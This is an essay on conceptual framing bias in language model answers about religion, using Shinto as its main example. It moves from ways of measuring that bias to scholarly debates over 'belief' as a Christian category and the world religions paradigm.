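# Measuring conceptual framing bias in language model outputs

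## What is the difference between biased attitudes and biased categories?

Conceptual framing bias means describing one tradition through categories taken from another in a way that distorts it, whatever the tone. It can occur in an encyclopedia, a school textbook or the output of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Discussion of religious bias in language models usually concerns attitudinal bias instead, which is more favourable or more hostile treatment of one group than another, in sentiment, stereotypes, advice or refusals. A model's output can be equally courteous about every religion and still describe them all as if they were versions of one religion.

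Suppose that someone puts the question "What is Shinto?" to two chatbots. The answers below are fictional.

> Shinto is the much-loved traditional religion of Japan. Its followers believe in kami, gods or spirits present in nature and in ancestors, and the chief kami is the sun goddess Amaterasu. Shinto has no founder and no single scripture, but two early eighth-century books, the *Kojiki* and the *Nihon Shoki*, contain its beautiful account of how the gods made the islands of Japan.

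> Shinto is a much-loved part of life in Japan, and it centres on the local shrine. Parents bring a new baby there, and crowds come at New Year. Visitors rinse their hands and mouths before they approach. At the shrine's festival, often a beautiful sight, neighbours carry its kami through the streets in a portable shrine. Many of the same families go to a Buddhist temple for funerals.

A specialist might disagree with the emphasis of either answer but would find few errors. The belief answer covers what followers believe, which god ranks highest, and which books come closest to scripture. The shrine answer covers places, dates in the year, washing, and ties among neighbours.

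A sentiment score, which places a text on a scale from hostile to friendly, cannot distinguish the two answers. The simplest programs look up each word in a list of approving and disapproving words and add up the results, while newer ones learn from texts that people have already rated. Both answers contain the same two words of praise, "much-loved" and "beautiful", and no words of blame. A word list that counted "festival" as cheerful would score the shrine answer slightly higher, but that gap would have nothing to do with the categories.

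Comparing a model's answers about different religions does not help detect a biased category. A tester looking for unequal treatment can keep the question fixed, change only the name of the religion, and compare the answers. Suppose the model answers every time by describing what followers believe, whom they worship, and what they read, then adds two compliments. The comparison would show equal treatment, but that equality would itself be a symptom of the bias, because it would come from using the same belief-based outline for every tradition.

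What, then, is wrong with the belief answer? The trouble lies in what a reader would go on to infer. Someone who knew only that answer would expect a person who doubts that Amaterasu exists to have no reason to visit a shrine, and would expect nobody to take part in both Shinto and Buddhism. Both expectations fail for a great many Japanese households. The phrase "no founder and no single scripture" is also odd, once one notices it. It describes Shinto by what it lacks, and the list of things to lack comes from religions that have them. (How far "belief" is itself a Christian category is a matter of long dispute among scholars of religion.)

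Both halves of the definition matter, because a borrowed category does not necessarily distort. Scholars regularly describe traditions in outsiders' terms, often usefully. The shrine answer is not neutral either. Before 1945 the Japanese state classed shrine rites as civic duty rather than religion, so it could expect Christians and Buddhists to attend them. An account of Shinto as custom and neighbourhood, with the gods in the background, fits that policy fairly well. A worshipper who prays to Amaterasu at her shrine in Ise might prefer the belief answer.

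A text can also show biased attitudes without using biased categories. A hostile writer who called shrine festivals a waste of public money would show attitudinal bias, but might still describe them in terms that any participant would recognise.

### Errors, omissions and stereotypes

Factual errors and stereotypes are easy to confuse with conceptual framing bias. If a model dates the *Kojiki* to the fifteenth century instead of 712, that is a factual error, and correcting the date fixes it. If a model's answer treats a man as a nationalist because he visits shrines, that is a stereotype, a trait attributed to a person because of his group, and a form of attitudinal bias.

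Omission is harder to distinguish from framing, because any way of organising a subject leaves something out. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), a report on several studies of AI systems, gives a clear example of omission. David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, observed that the systems encourage people to discuss life's challenges with parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not with a pastor, a rabbi or an imam. According to the article, secularism can become the default if models never mention religion.

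One way to tell omission from distortion is to try to repair the answer. Adding the sentence "Followers express these beliefs by visiting shrines" to the belief answer fixes the omission, but it still presents the visits as an expression of belief, which is the arrangement that misled the reader. To remove the distortion, a writer would have to change the answer's outline, and could do so without correcting any facts.

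### Other meanings of "framing"

In psychology, a framing effect is a change in people's choices when the same options are worded differently. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the standard demonstration in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option read "200 people will be saved", 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When it read "400 people will die", only 22% did. The two wordings are equivalent, so the effect is in the reader. Conceptual framing bias is instead a property of the text, whether or not it alters anyone's choices, and it can involve answers that are not equivalent, like the two about Shinto. The shared term causes some confusion, because research on language models often uses "framing" in the psychologists'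 sense, for shifts in a model's answer when someone rewords the prompt.

Scholars of the news media use "framing" in a sense closer to the one meant here. In *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* (1993), the political communication scholar Robert Entman gave an influential definition of framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them salient, so as to promote a certain view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what to do. Entman had earlier compared how American news media covered the shooting down of two airliners. The coverage presented a Soviet fighter's downing of a Korean airliner in 1983 as an atrocity, but a US warship's downing of an Iranian airliner in 1988 as a technical failure.

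The Shinto answers also involve selection and salience. But a news frame of this sort favors one side of a dispute, and people on the other side can usually identify it and offer a competing frame. The belief answer neither favors nor opposes Shinto, so an editor checking for slanted coverage would probably approve it.

In *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, Marta Recasens, Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Dan Jurafsky (2013) studied bias at the level of single words. They collected edits that Wikipedia contributors had made to remove bias, and found two classes of problem. "Framing bias" covers loaded or one-sided words, such as saying that an army "liberated" a city rather than "captured" it. "Epistemological bias" covers wording that affects whether a reader takes a claim to be true. For example, "she realised that" presupposes the claim is true, while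 "she claimed that" casts doubt on it. They also built a program to find the biased word in a sentence, and it did almost as well as people.

That work is useful for studying loaded words, but it helps little with categories. An editor might change "followers claim that kami live in the mountains" to "followers believe that kami live in the mountains". In the terms of Recasens and colleagues, the edit removes a bias, because "claim" invited doubt. But the passage may be just as creed-centred as before, meaning that it treats assent to stated doctrines as what defines the tradition, and the neutral word "believe" is what introduces that category.

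### Models, benchmarks and judges

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and adds it to the text. The probabilities come from training. A developer first adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. The developer then trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers.

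A model usually picks its answer partly at random, so the same question can bring the belief answer on one try and something nearer the shrine answer on the next. One transcript therefore proves very little, and a tester has to ask many times. Later training can also remove hostility and leave the categories unchanged, because a rater who marks answers for courtesy and accuracy has no reason to mark the belief answer down. The default answer, the one a model gives when the prompt names no culture, viewpoint or method, therefore matters most. Someone who types "What is Shinto?" has not asked for any particular outline, and gets whichever one the training has made likely.

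A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and a scoring rule that let testers compare models. A recent example is the AllFaith Benchmark, from a consortium of universities called CEFE-AI. According to Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark*, it includes hundreds of real-world ethical questions from ChatGPT transcripts and from members of faith communities. The researchers ran it on 14 models, including some from Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenAI. Most of the 1,125 Americans they surveyed expected religious perspectives in answers to ethical questions, but nearly all the models failed to supply any.

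This is again a finding about omission. Axios reported that the researchers want models to recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. A model could do that and still be creed-centred. If a grieving family in Japan asked for help, it might add a considerate paragraph on Shinto beliefs about the afterlife. The paragraph would raise the model's score on a count of religious content, although the family may well be arranging the funeral with a Buddhist priest.

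Reading thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so testers often use an LLM judge, a large language model that scores other models' answers. The judge receives the question, the answer and written instructions, and it returns a mark, perhaps from 1 to 5 for respectfulness. The instructions determine what the mark measures, so if they mention only respect, the judge would be right to give the two Shinto answers the same mark.

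### Seventy million requests a week

More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. OpenAI analysed requests about religion from September 2025 to September 2026 and found about 70 million a week. The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026) reports that about 45% of these requests concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism, with that 1% amounting to some 700,000 requests a week. By purpose, 22 million requests a week were for studying religious texts, 16 million were for understanding practices and holidays, and a similar number concerned beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance.

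These question counts show how large the audience is, but not how ChatGPT described anything to it. Many of the questions also specify their own categories. Nearly half of the messages about Christianity were about Bible passages, against 13% about worship, sermons or church practices. A model that answers a question about a passage by discussing the text has not imposed a category. The model's default outline matters more when the question is open, and more still when the person asking has no independent knowledge of the tradition. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* suggests that some of the requests may come from people who want to learn about other faiths, and they would find it hard to notice a category that does not fit.

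The categories in OpenAI's analysis have gaps. The five named religions add up to 86% of requests. Neither The Christian Post nor Christian Today explains what makes up the other 14%, which would be nearly 10 million requests a week, or gives a figure for Shinto. In *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, an article for the Pagan news site The Wild Hunt, Tejeda y Moreno (2026) asked how OpenAI recognises and counts requests about the practices of minority faiths, including modern Paganism and Witchcraft.

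The same question arises for Shinto, where it involves more than the size of the group. A mother who asks what to wear when she takes her baby to the local shrine may not consider the visit religious. Whoever designs the count has to decide whether her request is about a religion, and which one, before anyone can classify it under practices or beliefs.

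## Is "belief" a Christian category?

The belief answer about Shinto relied on a verb, "believe", that many anthropologists and historians of religion distrust. Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, Rodney Needham, Wilfred Cantwell Smith, Jean Pouillon, Malcolm Ruel and Talal Asad built the case against it. They disagreed on a good deal, but their arguments fit together roughly as follows:

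1. What English speakers now mean by religious belief, assent to a statement such as "God exists", took shape over many centuries, largely within Christianity.
2. Many peoples have no word with that meaning and no obvious need of one.
3. A writer who says that these peoples "believe in" their gods or spirits therefore credits them with a state of mind that they may not have.
4. The same writer also makes that state of mind the core of their religion, because it seems to be the core of Christianity.

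### How "believe" changed its meaning

Smith, a historian of religion who spent much of his career on Islam, traced the English verb in *Belief and History* (1977) and *Faith and Belief* (1979). "I believe" originally meant something like "I hold dear" or "I give my allegiance". *Wilfred Cantwell Smith's Concept of Faith* (Stevens, 1985) describes three changes that Smith found. First, the verb's object changed from a person to a statement. People spoke of believing a friend, then of believing the friend's word, and then of believing that something was the case. Second, the usual subject changed from "I" to "he" or "they", so a verb for making a commitment became a verb for reporting other people's opinions. Third, believing had once implied that the thing was true and that the speaker stood by it, but it later implied doubt and finally error, as when someone says that a child believes in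 the tooth fairy. In a passage that First Things quotes in *Faith*, Smith wrote that a statement about someone's believing now reports that "the idea of God is part of the furniture of his mind".

Needham, an Oxford anthropologist, had traced the word's history further back in *Belief, Language, and Experience* (1972). Jonathan Lanman summarises that history in *In Defence of "Belief"* (2008) before replying to it. The English word descends from an Indo-European root meaning to love or desire. Its religious sense owes more to the Greek translation of the Hebrew Bible, which used *pisteuein*, a verb of trust and loyalty, for a Hebrew verb that mostly expressed the trust between God and the people of Israel. Ruel made a similar point about the Hebrew root, which described the "reliability or trustworthiness" of a servant, a witness or a messenger (quoted in another First Things article, *Faith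 and belief*). Paul's letters then tied the Greek verb to obedience, and it came to refer mainly to accepting the message about Christ.

In a passage that Bae (2017) quotes, Ruel's *Christians as Believers* (1982) traces the idea of belief through four periods. The first Christians emerged as a community of believers. By the Council of Nicaea, the Church was establishing official creeds. At the Reformation, Luther redefined what it means to believe. In the present period, the idea has spread well beyond churches, so that people talk of believing in democracy or human rights.

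Harrison (2024), in *Languages of Belief*, thinks it is only partly right that assent to doctrine became the test of a Christian at Nicaea. The emperor Constantine invited some 300 bishops there in 325, and they issued twelve doctrinal articles that open with "We believe". Constantine would have preferred them to worship together and keep their speculations private. Few ordinary Christians could have explained how the Son is "eternally begotten" of the Father, so Harrison argues that for most of them believing meant trusting the Church to have got such things right, and compares reciting the creed to taking a wedding vow. Christians also came to say they believed in "one, holy, catholic and apostolic Church", where "believe" seems to express trust in the Church rather than the claim that it exists.

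The history is sound in outline, but Smith pressed it too far. He held that the idea of holding an opinion about a proposition does not appear in the Bible. Yet the Letter to the Hebrews requires anyone who approaches God to believe that God exists and rewards those who seek him. Harrison's version is easier to defend: trust was at the centre, but nobody can trust God without taking something about God to be true. Nor does the origin of a word settle its meaning now. ("Nice" once meant foolish.)

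Historically, belief in the sense of bare assent developed fairly late even among Christians, so the label "Christian category" is slightly misleading. Reducing the life of a medieval parish to the articles of the Nicene Creed would distort Christianity much as an answer framed around belief distorts Shinto.

### Languages without the word

Needham's own case was the Penan, a people of Borneo. He described a dream in which he was working among them and could not find the Penan words for "I believe in God". On waking, he realised that he had no way of knowing their attitude to Pesalong, one of their deities. The Institute for Human Ecology's *'Belief' Is a Big Word* reports that he also realised he did not know what he would be ascribing to the Penan if he spoke of their beliefs. He complained that his colleagues treated "belief" as "a word of as little ambiguity as 'spear' or 'cow'". He concluded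 that belief is not a distinct human capacity. He thought imagination has a basis in common human experience, whereas the idea of belief comes from the word and the habits of speech around it.

Pouillon, a French anthropologist, gave a more detailed linguistic case in *Remarks on the Verb "To Believe"* (1982). French makes distinctions that English blurs. *Croire à* something is to hold that it exists, *croire en* someone is to trust them, and *croire que* is to picture things a certain way. A Christian can therefore believe that the devil exists (*croire à*) without trusting him (*croire en*). The same verb can express conviction or doubt, since "I believe so" often means "I'm not sure".

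The Dangaleat of central Chad make sacrifices to the *margai*, spirits attached to particular places. Looking for equivalents of *croire* in their language, Pouillon found four verbs:

- *ábidé*, to carry out the rites faithfully, or to serve
- *ámniyé*, to trust or rely on, and also to be used to, as a rider is used to horses
- *ibiné*, to know
- *pakkine*, to suppose or guess

Between them these verbs cover every use of *croire*. But Pouillon argued that a translator cannot convey the ambiguity of the French verb, which joins certainty to doubt. The Dangaleat do not need that ambiguity. They serve the margai, trust them, know from experience that they exist, and try to guess what they want. A diviner tells them the sex and colour of the animal to kill and the date to kill it. Pouillon wrote that there is no more reason to "believe in" the margai than in the fall of a thrown stone. Christians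 need the verb because they affirm a God outside the created world, based on a revelation that they know other people dispute.

Pouillon also cited E. E. Evans-Pritchard, a British anthropologist who had studied the Nuer in what is now South Sudan. In *Nuer Religion* (1956), Evans-Pritchard explained that the Nuer phrase for "God is present" does not mean that there is a God, because to a Nuer that would be a pointless remark. Harrison adds the example of the Wari' of the Amazon basin, where missionary translators settled on a verb meaning to accept or agree to express believing in God. The Wari' said that their shamans "saw" and that the priests and missionaries "believed".

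These cases support the claim about words better than the claim about minds. People can have beliefs without a word for them, just as they had high blood pressure long before any language had a term for it. Pouillon's Dangaleat know that the margai exist and guess at their wishes, and many philosophers would count both the knowing and the guessing as belief. The evidence also rests on the judgement of a few outsiders, including several missionaries looking for a word that would fit a creed. The cases are better evidence of what people find worth saying. On Pouillon's account, a Dangaleat man explaining the margai would have much more to say about which animal to kill than about whether the margai exist.

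### Belief as the centre of every religion

Ruel was more concerned with writers applying the Christian idea of belief where it does not fit than with missing words. He listed four fallacies. Writers assume that belief is as central to every religion as it is to Christianity. They assume that what people believe is enough to explain what they do. They treat belief as an inner, psychological condition, although for much of Christian history it was also a public declaration. And they work harder to establish that people believe in something than to find out what kind of thing it is for them.

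These mistakes are easy to make, as in the sentence "Parents take babies to the shrine because they believe that the kami will protect them." It attributes the visit to an inner state, though some parents may go mainly because the grandparents expect it. Writers can use Ruel's list to check for such mistakes, but his evidence came mainly from the history of Christianity, so the list doesn't prove that any particular people differ from Christians.

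Scholars had long made belief part of the definition of religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* describes how the seventeenth-century writer Edward Herbert looked for what all religions share and arrived at five beliefs, the first in a supreme deity. In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Tylor shortened the definition to "belief in spiritual beings". The twentieth-century anthropologist Clifford Geertz offered a definition that looks much less centred on creeds. He described a religion as a system of symbols about the general order of existence. Through ritual and other performances, it gives people lasting dispositions and makes the group's conceptions seem real.

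Asad, an anthropologist who has written on both Christianity and Islam, criticised this definition in a 1983 essay that became the first chapter of *Genealogies of Religion* (1993). Geertz had written that, from the religious perspective, a person who wants to know must first believe. Asad thought Geertz had mistaken a modern, private form of Christianity for religion in general. He gave two examples from Christianity in which settled conviction did not come first. Augustine defended the use of imperial law against the Donatists, a rival church in North Africa, by arguing that pressure and discipline could bring people to the truth. Medieval monks, whom Asad described in a later chapter, learned humility by following their rule every day. Asad concluded that no universal definition of religion is possible, because the elements of any definition, and the act of defining, are products of particular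 histories.

This is slightly unfair to Geertz, who gave ritual a large role. But in his account, ritual serves to make conceptions convincing. That resembles the failed revision of the belief answer, which added shrine visits only as an expression of belief.

### A thinner definition, and creeds outside Christianity

Lanman works in the cognitive science of religion, which explains religious ideas by the ordinary workings of the mind. He accepts the critics' history of the word "belief" but thinks a clear definition can separate the word from that history. He defines belief as the state of a cognitive system that holds information as true "in the generation of further thought and behavior". The information need not take the form of a sentence. All humans have beliefs in this sense, and so do other animals. An infant who is surprised when a ball seems to pass through a wall believes something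 about solid objects. Scientists have redefined "planet" and "gravity" without giving up the words, and Lanman sees no reason to treat "belief" differently.

This is a good answer to Needham, but the definition is so minimal that it no longer distinguishes religious beliefs from others. A visitor to a shrine believes that the water is for rinsing, that the festival is in October, and perhaps that the kami can hear her. The definition gives no reason to treat the last of these beliefs as central to Shinto.

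Lanman is aware of this. In *belief*, a later essay for The Immanent Frame, he recalls asking people in Tokyo in 2018 whether they believed that kami exist. One of the most common answers, even from people who routinely visited shrines and temples, was "I don't know, I've never really thought about it". Lanman thinks many would assent if pushed, but the practice requires no deep commitment to the existence of kami.

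The same essay reports research in which people's quick, unconscious assumptions differed from the beliefs they reached by reflection. Justin Barrett found that Christians who hold that God is present everywhere also intuitively treat God as limited in space and time. Shaun Nichols and colleagues found that Tibetan monks who deny the existence of a lasting self still feared its annihilation. A list of doctrines may therefore be a poor guide to what even sincere believers take for granted.

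Some replies to the critics come from other religions' texts. Muslim scholars have a word for a creed, *ʿaqīda*, and have been writing creeds for more than a thousand years. Arabic also has a religious verb for believing, *āmana*, which Hammad (2016) examines in *Du Croire en langue arabe*. Nobody needs to borrow a category from Christianity to describe the tenth-century creed of al-Tahawi, which sets out what Sunni Muslims hold about God, the prophets and the Last Judgement.

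Islamic sources, however, connect assent with action. A famous hadith, a report about the Prophet Muhammad, lists things to believe in, such as God, the angels and the Last Day, and separately lists things to do, such as prayer, fasting and pilgrimage. Medieval theologians more or less equated faith with *taṣdīq*. According to Stevens, Smith took this word to mean recognising a truth, making it one's own and acting so that it comes true.

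Judaism has creeds, but Jewish thinkers have long argued about whether it should. In the twelfth century, Moses Maimonides drew up thirteen principles of Judaism and wrote that a Jew who rejected any of them had left the community. In the fifteenth century, Joseph Albo reduced the principles to three, and Isaac Abravanel argued that no part of the Torah is more fundamental than the rest.

Early Buddhist texts usually put right view first among the eight parts of the path to liberation. One discourse presents an ordinary form of right view as a set of statements, such as that good and bad deeds bear fruit and that there is another world. In a different discourse, the Buddha compares his teaching to a raft, which a sensible traveller leaves behind after crossing the river.

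These texts show that Christians are not the only people who care about correct doctrine. Describing Islam or Maimonides' Judaism as all practice and no doctrine would also distort them. But the existence of a creed does not show how much of a tradition depends on it.

### "Think" and "believe" in five countries

If religious belief were only a Western idea, speakers of other languages should have little reason to distinguish it from ordinary thinking. Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann (2021), in *To Believe Is Not to Think*, tested this in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. Earlier research had shown that Americans tend to say someone "believes" that Jesus turned water into wine but "thinks" that George Washington was the first US president. For each of the other languages, the team consulted native speakers and anthropologists to choose two verbs that seemed to work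 similarly.

In the first experiment, 344 people completed 25 sentences by choosing one of the two verbs. Ten sentences had Christian or Buddhist content, and fifteen were matter-of-fact, such as one about Brazil being in South America. In the second experiment, another 388 people filled the gap in the same sentences with their own words.

The third experiment, with 328 people, used pairs of short stories that ended in the same sentence. In one pair, Kerry refuses aspirin because of what she learned at medical school, and Terry refuses it because her church teaches that prayer is the way to cure illness. Participants chose whether to say that each woman "thinks" or "believes" that aspirin is not a cure.

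The table gives the regression coefficients that Van Leeuwen and colleagues reported. A higher coefficient means that religious content, or a religious story, shifted people more strongly towards "believe" or its counterpart.

| Country | Religion of participants | Verbs | Chosen verb | Own words | Matched stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mostly Christian or unaffiliated | *think / believe* | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
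| Ghana | Overwhelmingly Christian | *dwen / gye dzi* | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Thailand | Buddhist | *kit / chu'a* | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| China | Unaffiliated | *rènwéi / xiāngxìn* | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Vanuatu | Overwhelmingly Christian | *ting / bilif* | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Every result is statistically significant except the one for Ghana in the matched stories. That sample was rural, and the difference seemed to appear in a small follow-up with Ghanaian undergraduates. The team suggests that the rural result may be an artifact of the experiment, or that many people there hold religious ideas in a more matter-of-fact way.

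The team also ruled out some simpler explanations. If "believe" merely signalled doubt, people should have used it more for obscure facts than for familiar ones, and they did not. If it signalled disagreement, they should have used it more for other people's religions, but participants in Ghana and Vanuatu used it more for their own. A difference in subject matter cannot explain the aspirin result, because both stories end with the same claim.

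This is good evidence against the view that only Western Christians distinguish religious belief from everyday thinking. The Thai results are especially strong evidence because the participants were Buddhists and showed the difference in all three experiments. Vanuatu is a weaker case because nearly all the participants were Christian, and Bislama is an English-based creole in which *bilif* is recognisably the English word. The team left open how the verbs in each language acquired their meanings.

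The results also pose a small problem for Lanman's broad definition of belief as "holding information as true". If people distinguish religious belief from matter-of-fact belief, the definition may cover two rather different attitudes. Lanman accepts this and finds Van Leeuwen's case for a separate religious attitude convincing.

The experiments show less about how anyone's religion works. In every item, participants chose a verb to go before a statement the researchers had written. Nobody asked them whether such statements mattered much to them. A Thai Buddhist could choose *chu'a* for every sentence about the Buddha and still talk mostly about giving food to monks when describing her own religious life.

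### Having beliefs and organising a religion around them

Much of this debate conflates the claim that people everywhere have beliefs with the claim that belief organises every tradition. On the second claim, belief determines who belongs to a tradition, explains what its members do, and provides the right outline for describing it.

People everywhere very probably have beliefs, and on Lanman's definition this could hardly be false. But this does not mean that belief organises every tradition. A single tradition that works differently would refute that claim, and Lanman's own conversations in Tokyo suggest that shrine-going in Japan is one.

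To charge an answer with conceptual framing bias, a critic need only deny that belief organises every tradition. Even if Needham was wrong and every visitor to a Japanese shrine has beliefs about kami, an answer that presents Shinto mainly as a set of beliefs would still mislead readers about who visits shrines and why. It would misrepresent the part those beliefs play in Shinto.

A critic of a model's answer therefore needs evidence about the particular tradition, but does not need to settle any question in the philosophy of mind. Sometimes the evidence will favour the model, since a summary of Maimonides' thirteen principles ought to be about beliefs. The verb "believe" is not itself the problem. "Many visitors believe that the kami hear them" may well be true, and it leaves open how much the belief matters, whereas "Shinto is the belief in kami" defines the tradition by that belief.

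## What is the world religions paradigm, and what does it distort?

The world religions paradigm is scholars' name for the habit of dividing religious life into a few large, comparable systems, each with its doctrines, texts and followers. The usual list is Christianity, Judaism, Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism, and some versions add Sikhism, Confucianism or Daoism. Most people learn what "a religion" is from school lessons and encyclopedias that use this division, so a writer can give a belief-centred account of Shinto without holding any theory about belief.

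### From Tiele to the British classroom

Eighteenth-century Europeans generally recognized four religions: Christianity, Judaism, Islam and paganism. In lectures in 1870, the Oxford philologist Friedrich Max Müller listed eight, all with sacred books, and sorted them by language family. *World Religions in the World* (Chidester, 2018) notes that Müller admitted the scheme left out "the largest portion of mankind".

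In a history published in English in 1877, the Dutch scholar Cornelis Tiele ranked religions by stage of development, from nature religions through mythological and doctrinal ones to universal religions, which address all of humanity. He placed only Buddhism, Christianity and Islam in the last stage. In 1915 the German sociologist Max Weber used the number of followers instead. His "world religions" were the five with large numbers of followers: Confucianism, Hinduism, Buddhism, Christianity and Islam. He also studied Judaism, which was far smaller, because it had influenced Christianity and Islam.

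The list entered British classrooms in the 1960s and 1970s. Until then, religious instruction in state schools had been mostly Christian, and reformers wanted pupils to learn about other religions too. The philosopher Ninian Smart, who founded the religious studies department at Lancaster University, helped set up the Shap Working Party on World Religions in Education in 1969.

Smart's own scheme eventually had seven dimensions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: experience, doctrine, narrative, ethics, ritual, institutions and material things. Doctrine was only one of the seven, so the scheme was not especially creed-centred. The version that spread was narrower. In The Religious Studies Project's *The World Religions Paradigm*, the scholar James Cox describes a model that classifies religions by their main beliefs, historical development, scriptures and founders, and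 his description does not mention ritual.

### Objections to the list and to the outline

Jonathan Z. Smith, a historian of religion at the University of Chicago, argued that a religion makes the list of world religions if it has had enough power and numbers to shape or obstruct Western history. In his view, scholars can group the others together because Western states have rarely had to deal with them.

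Figures from 2005 that Chidester cites support Smith. African traditional and diasporic religions had about 100 million followers, the eighth-largest total in the world, yet the conventional lists never include them and nearly always include Judaism, which had roughly a seventh as many. Textbooks that did include Indigenous traditions called them "primal", "basic" or "nonscriptural nature religions". Some early promoters of the subject were also frank about its uses. In 1847 the theologian F. D. Maurice recommended it to a nation that was trading with other countries, conquering them or keeping possession of them.

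*The Invention of World Religions* (Masuzawa, 2005) traces how an openly Christian ranking of religions became a respectful list. Nineteenth-century scholars divided peoples into Aryan and Semitic by their languages, and came to see Buddhism as Aryan and Islam as Semitic. By the early twentieth century, the German theologian Ernst Troeltsch could accept that the world had many religions. But he also held that "religion itself" underlay them all, and Masuzawa thinks this preserved European Christianity's claim to be universal in the language of pluralism.

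Schmiedel (2021), in *Supremacy Smugglers?*, defends Troeltsch on one point. Masuzawa wrote that the idea of "religion itself" came from nowhere, but Troeltsch had argued for it in an article of almost two hundred pages. He had also warned against looking for one definition to fit every case. But Schmiedel also finds passages that support Masuzawa. Troeltsch's respect for Islam was apparently sincere. He called Muhammad a true prophet and wanted missionaries to stop trying to convert Muslims. But he still judged Islam by a Christian standard, and placed it below Christianity as a religion of law and of fear before an arbitrary God.

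Suzanne Owen, a religious studies scholar, objected to the outline more than the list. In *The World Religions Paradigm* (2011), she argued that schools had included non-Christian religions but remodelled them on liberal Western Christian values. Textbooks, for instance, leave out Hinduism as villagers practise it. Christopher Cotter and David Robertson, who edited *After World Religions* (2016), added that the outline favours literate elites, whose reading of the texts is taken to represent everyone else's practice.

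A publisher could answer Smith's objection by adding a chapter on an Indigenous tradition, but Owen's would still apply if that chapter began with the founder, the scripture and the main beliefs.

### Filling in the template

The table below applies the usual headings to Christianity, to Shinto and to the tradition of the Yoruba, a people of south-western Nigeria and Benin.

| Heading | Christianity | Shinto | Yoruba tradition |
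|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Jesus | None | None |
| Scripture | The Bible | *Kojiki* and *Nihon Shoki* | Verses that diviners memorise |
| Deity | One God in three persons | Amaterasu and countless other kami | Olodumare and hundreds of *orisha* |
| Doctrines | The creeds | None with general authority | None with general authority |
| Followers | People who profess the faith | Households near a shrine; visitors | Families, towns, initiates and diviners' clients |
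| One affiliation per person | Usually | Rarely | Often not |

The Christian column is easy to fill in because the headings came from Christianity, but they suit some Christians better than others. Quakers have no creed, and some Christians believe in reincarnation, which a textbook chapter on Christianity would probably not mention.

For Shinto, the founder and doctrine cells are empty. The Japanese government tried to give it a doctrine in 1872, when it issued three official teachings, which included revering the kami and obeying the emperor, and sent preachers around the country to explain them. The campaign failed, and the government ended it in the 1880s.

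The entry in the scripture cell is misleading. The imperial court commissioned both books as chronicles that traced its descent from the gods, and a visitor to a shrine need not have read either. The deity cell is misleading too, because a shopkeeper who prays for good business at one of Japan's thousands of Inari shrines is addressing a different kami from Amaterasu. As for followers, a shrine may count every household in its district as parishioners, including people who have never thought of themselves as belonging to anything called Shinto.

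Filling in the scripture cell for Yoruba religion causes a different distortion. A client brings a problem to a diviner, who casts palm nuts or a chain to arrive at one of 256 figures. The diviner recites that figure's verses until the client recognises one that fits, and that verse indicates what sacrifice to make. The word "scripture" conveys the verses' authority but leaves out the casting, the client's choice and the sacrifice. Leaving the cell blank is no better, since it leads to labels such as "non-literate religion".

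Scholars have disagreed about what belongs in the Yoruba deity cell. Olodumare is the supreme being but has few if any shrines or priests, and most worship goes to the orisha, powers such as the thunder god Shango and the river goddess Osun. In *Olódùmarè: God in Yoruba Belief* (1962), Bolaji Idowu, a Yoruba scholar and Methodist minister, put Olodumare at the centre and treated the orisha as Olodumare's ministers. In 1970 the Ugandan writer Okot p'Bitek complained that African scholars like Idowu were dressing African deities in borrowed robes to impress Christians. Idowu's account may still be right about some worshippers, but he chose an outline familiar to Methodists even though he was Yoruba himself.

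Empty cells do less harm than wrong ones, because readers can at least see from a blank that something does not fit. The template also has no rows for place, season, purity or kinship, which would be among the first things many shrine-goers or Yoruba families would need to explain.

### How Hinduism became one religion

"Hindu" began as a Persian word for people who lived around and beyond the river Indus. "Hinduism" is an English coinage of the late eighteenth century, and British rule gave it practical importance. In 1772 Warren Hastings, the governor of Bengal, ruled that courts should settle matters such as marriage and inheritance by the Quran for Muslims and by the *shastras*, Sanskrit treatises on law and duty, for Hindus. Judges therefore needed authoritative books and Brahmin scholars to interpret them, but local custom often differed from the books. From the 1870s, census officials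 across British India also had to assign each person a religion.

The category fitted badly, as the officials discovered. For the 1911 census, they checked how well people they had classed as Hindus met a list of supposedly Hindu criteria. In the Central Provinces, a quarter of them rejected the supremacy of Brahmins and the authority of the Vedas, the oldest Sanskrit scriptures. A quarter did not worship the great Hindu gods, and two-fifths ate beef.

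In *Who Invented Hinduism?* (1999), the historian David Lorenzen showed that Indian writers were contrasting Hindus with Muslims centuries before British rule, in worship and doctrine as well as ancestry. Some scholars' conclusion that the British invented Hinduism therefore goes too far. The British contributed a single legal and statistical category built around texts.

Hindus then used the category for their own purposes. The Bengali reformer Rammohun Roy was writing about "Hinduism" by 1816, and argued that its oldest scriptures taught the worship of one God. The Arya Samaj, a reform movement founded in 1875, rejected images and treated the Vedas as the supreme scripture. In 1923, the Hindu nationalist V. D. Savarkar instead defined a Hindu by ancestry and by devotion to India as both fatherland and holy land. Under this definition, an atheist such as Savarkar himself could be a Hindu.

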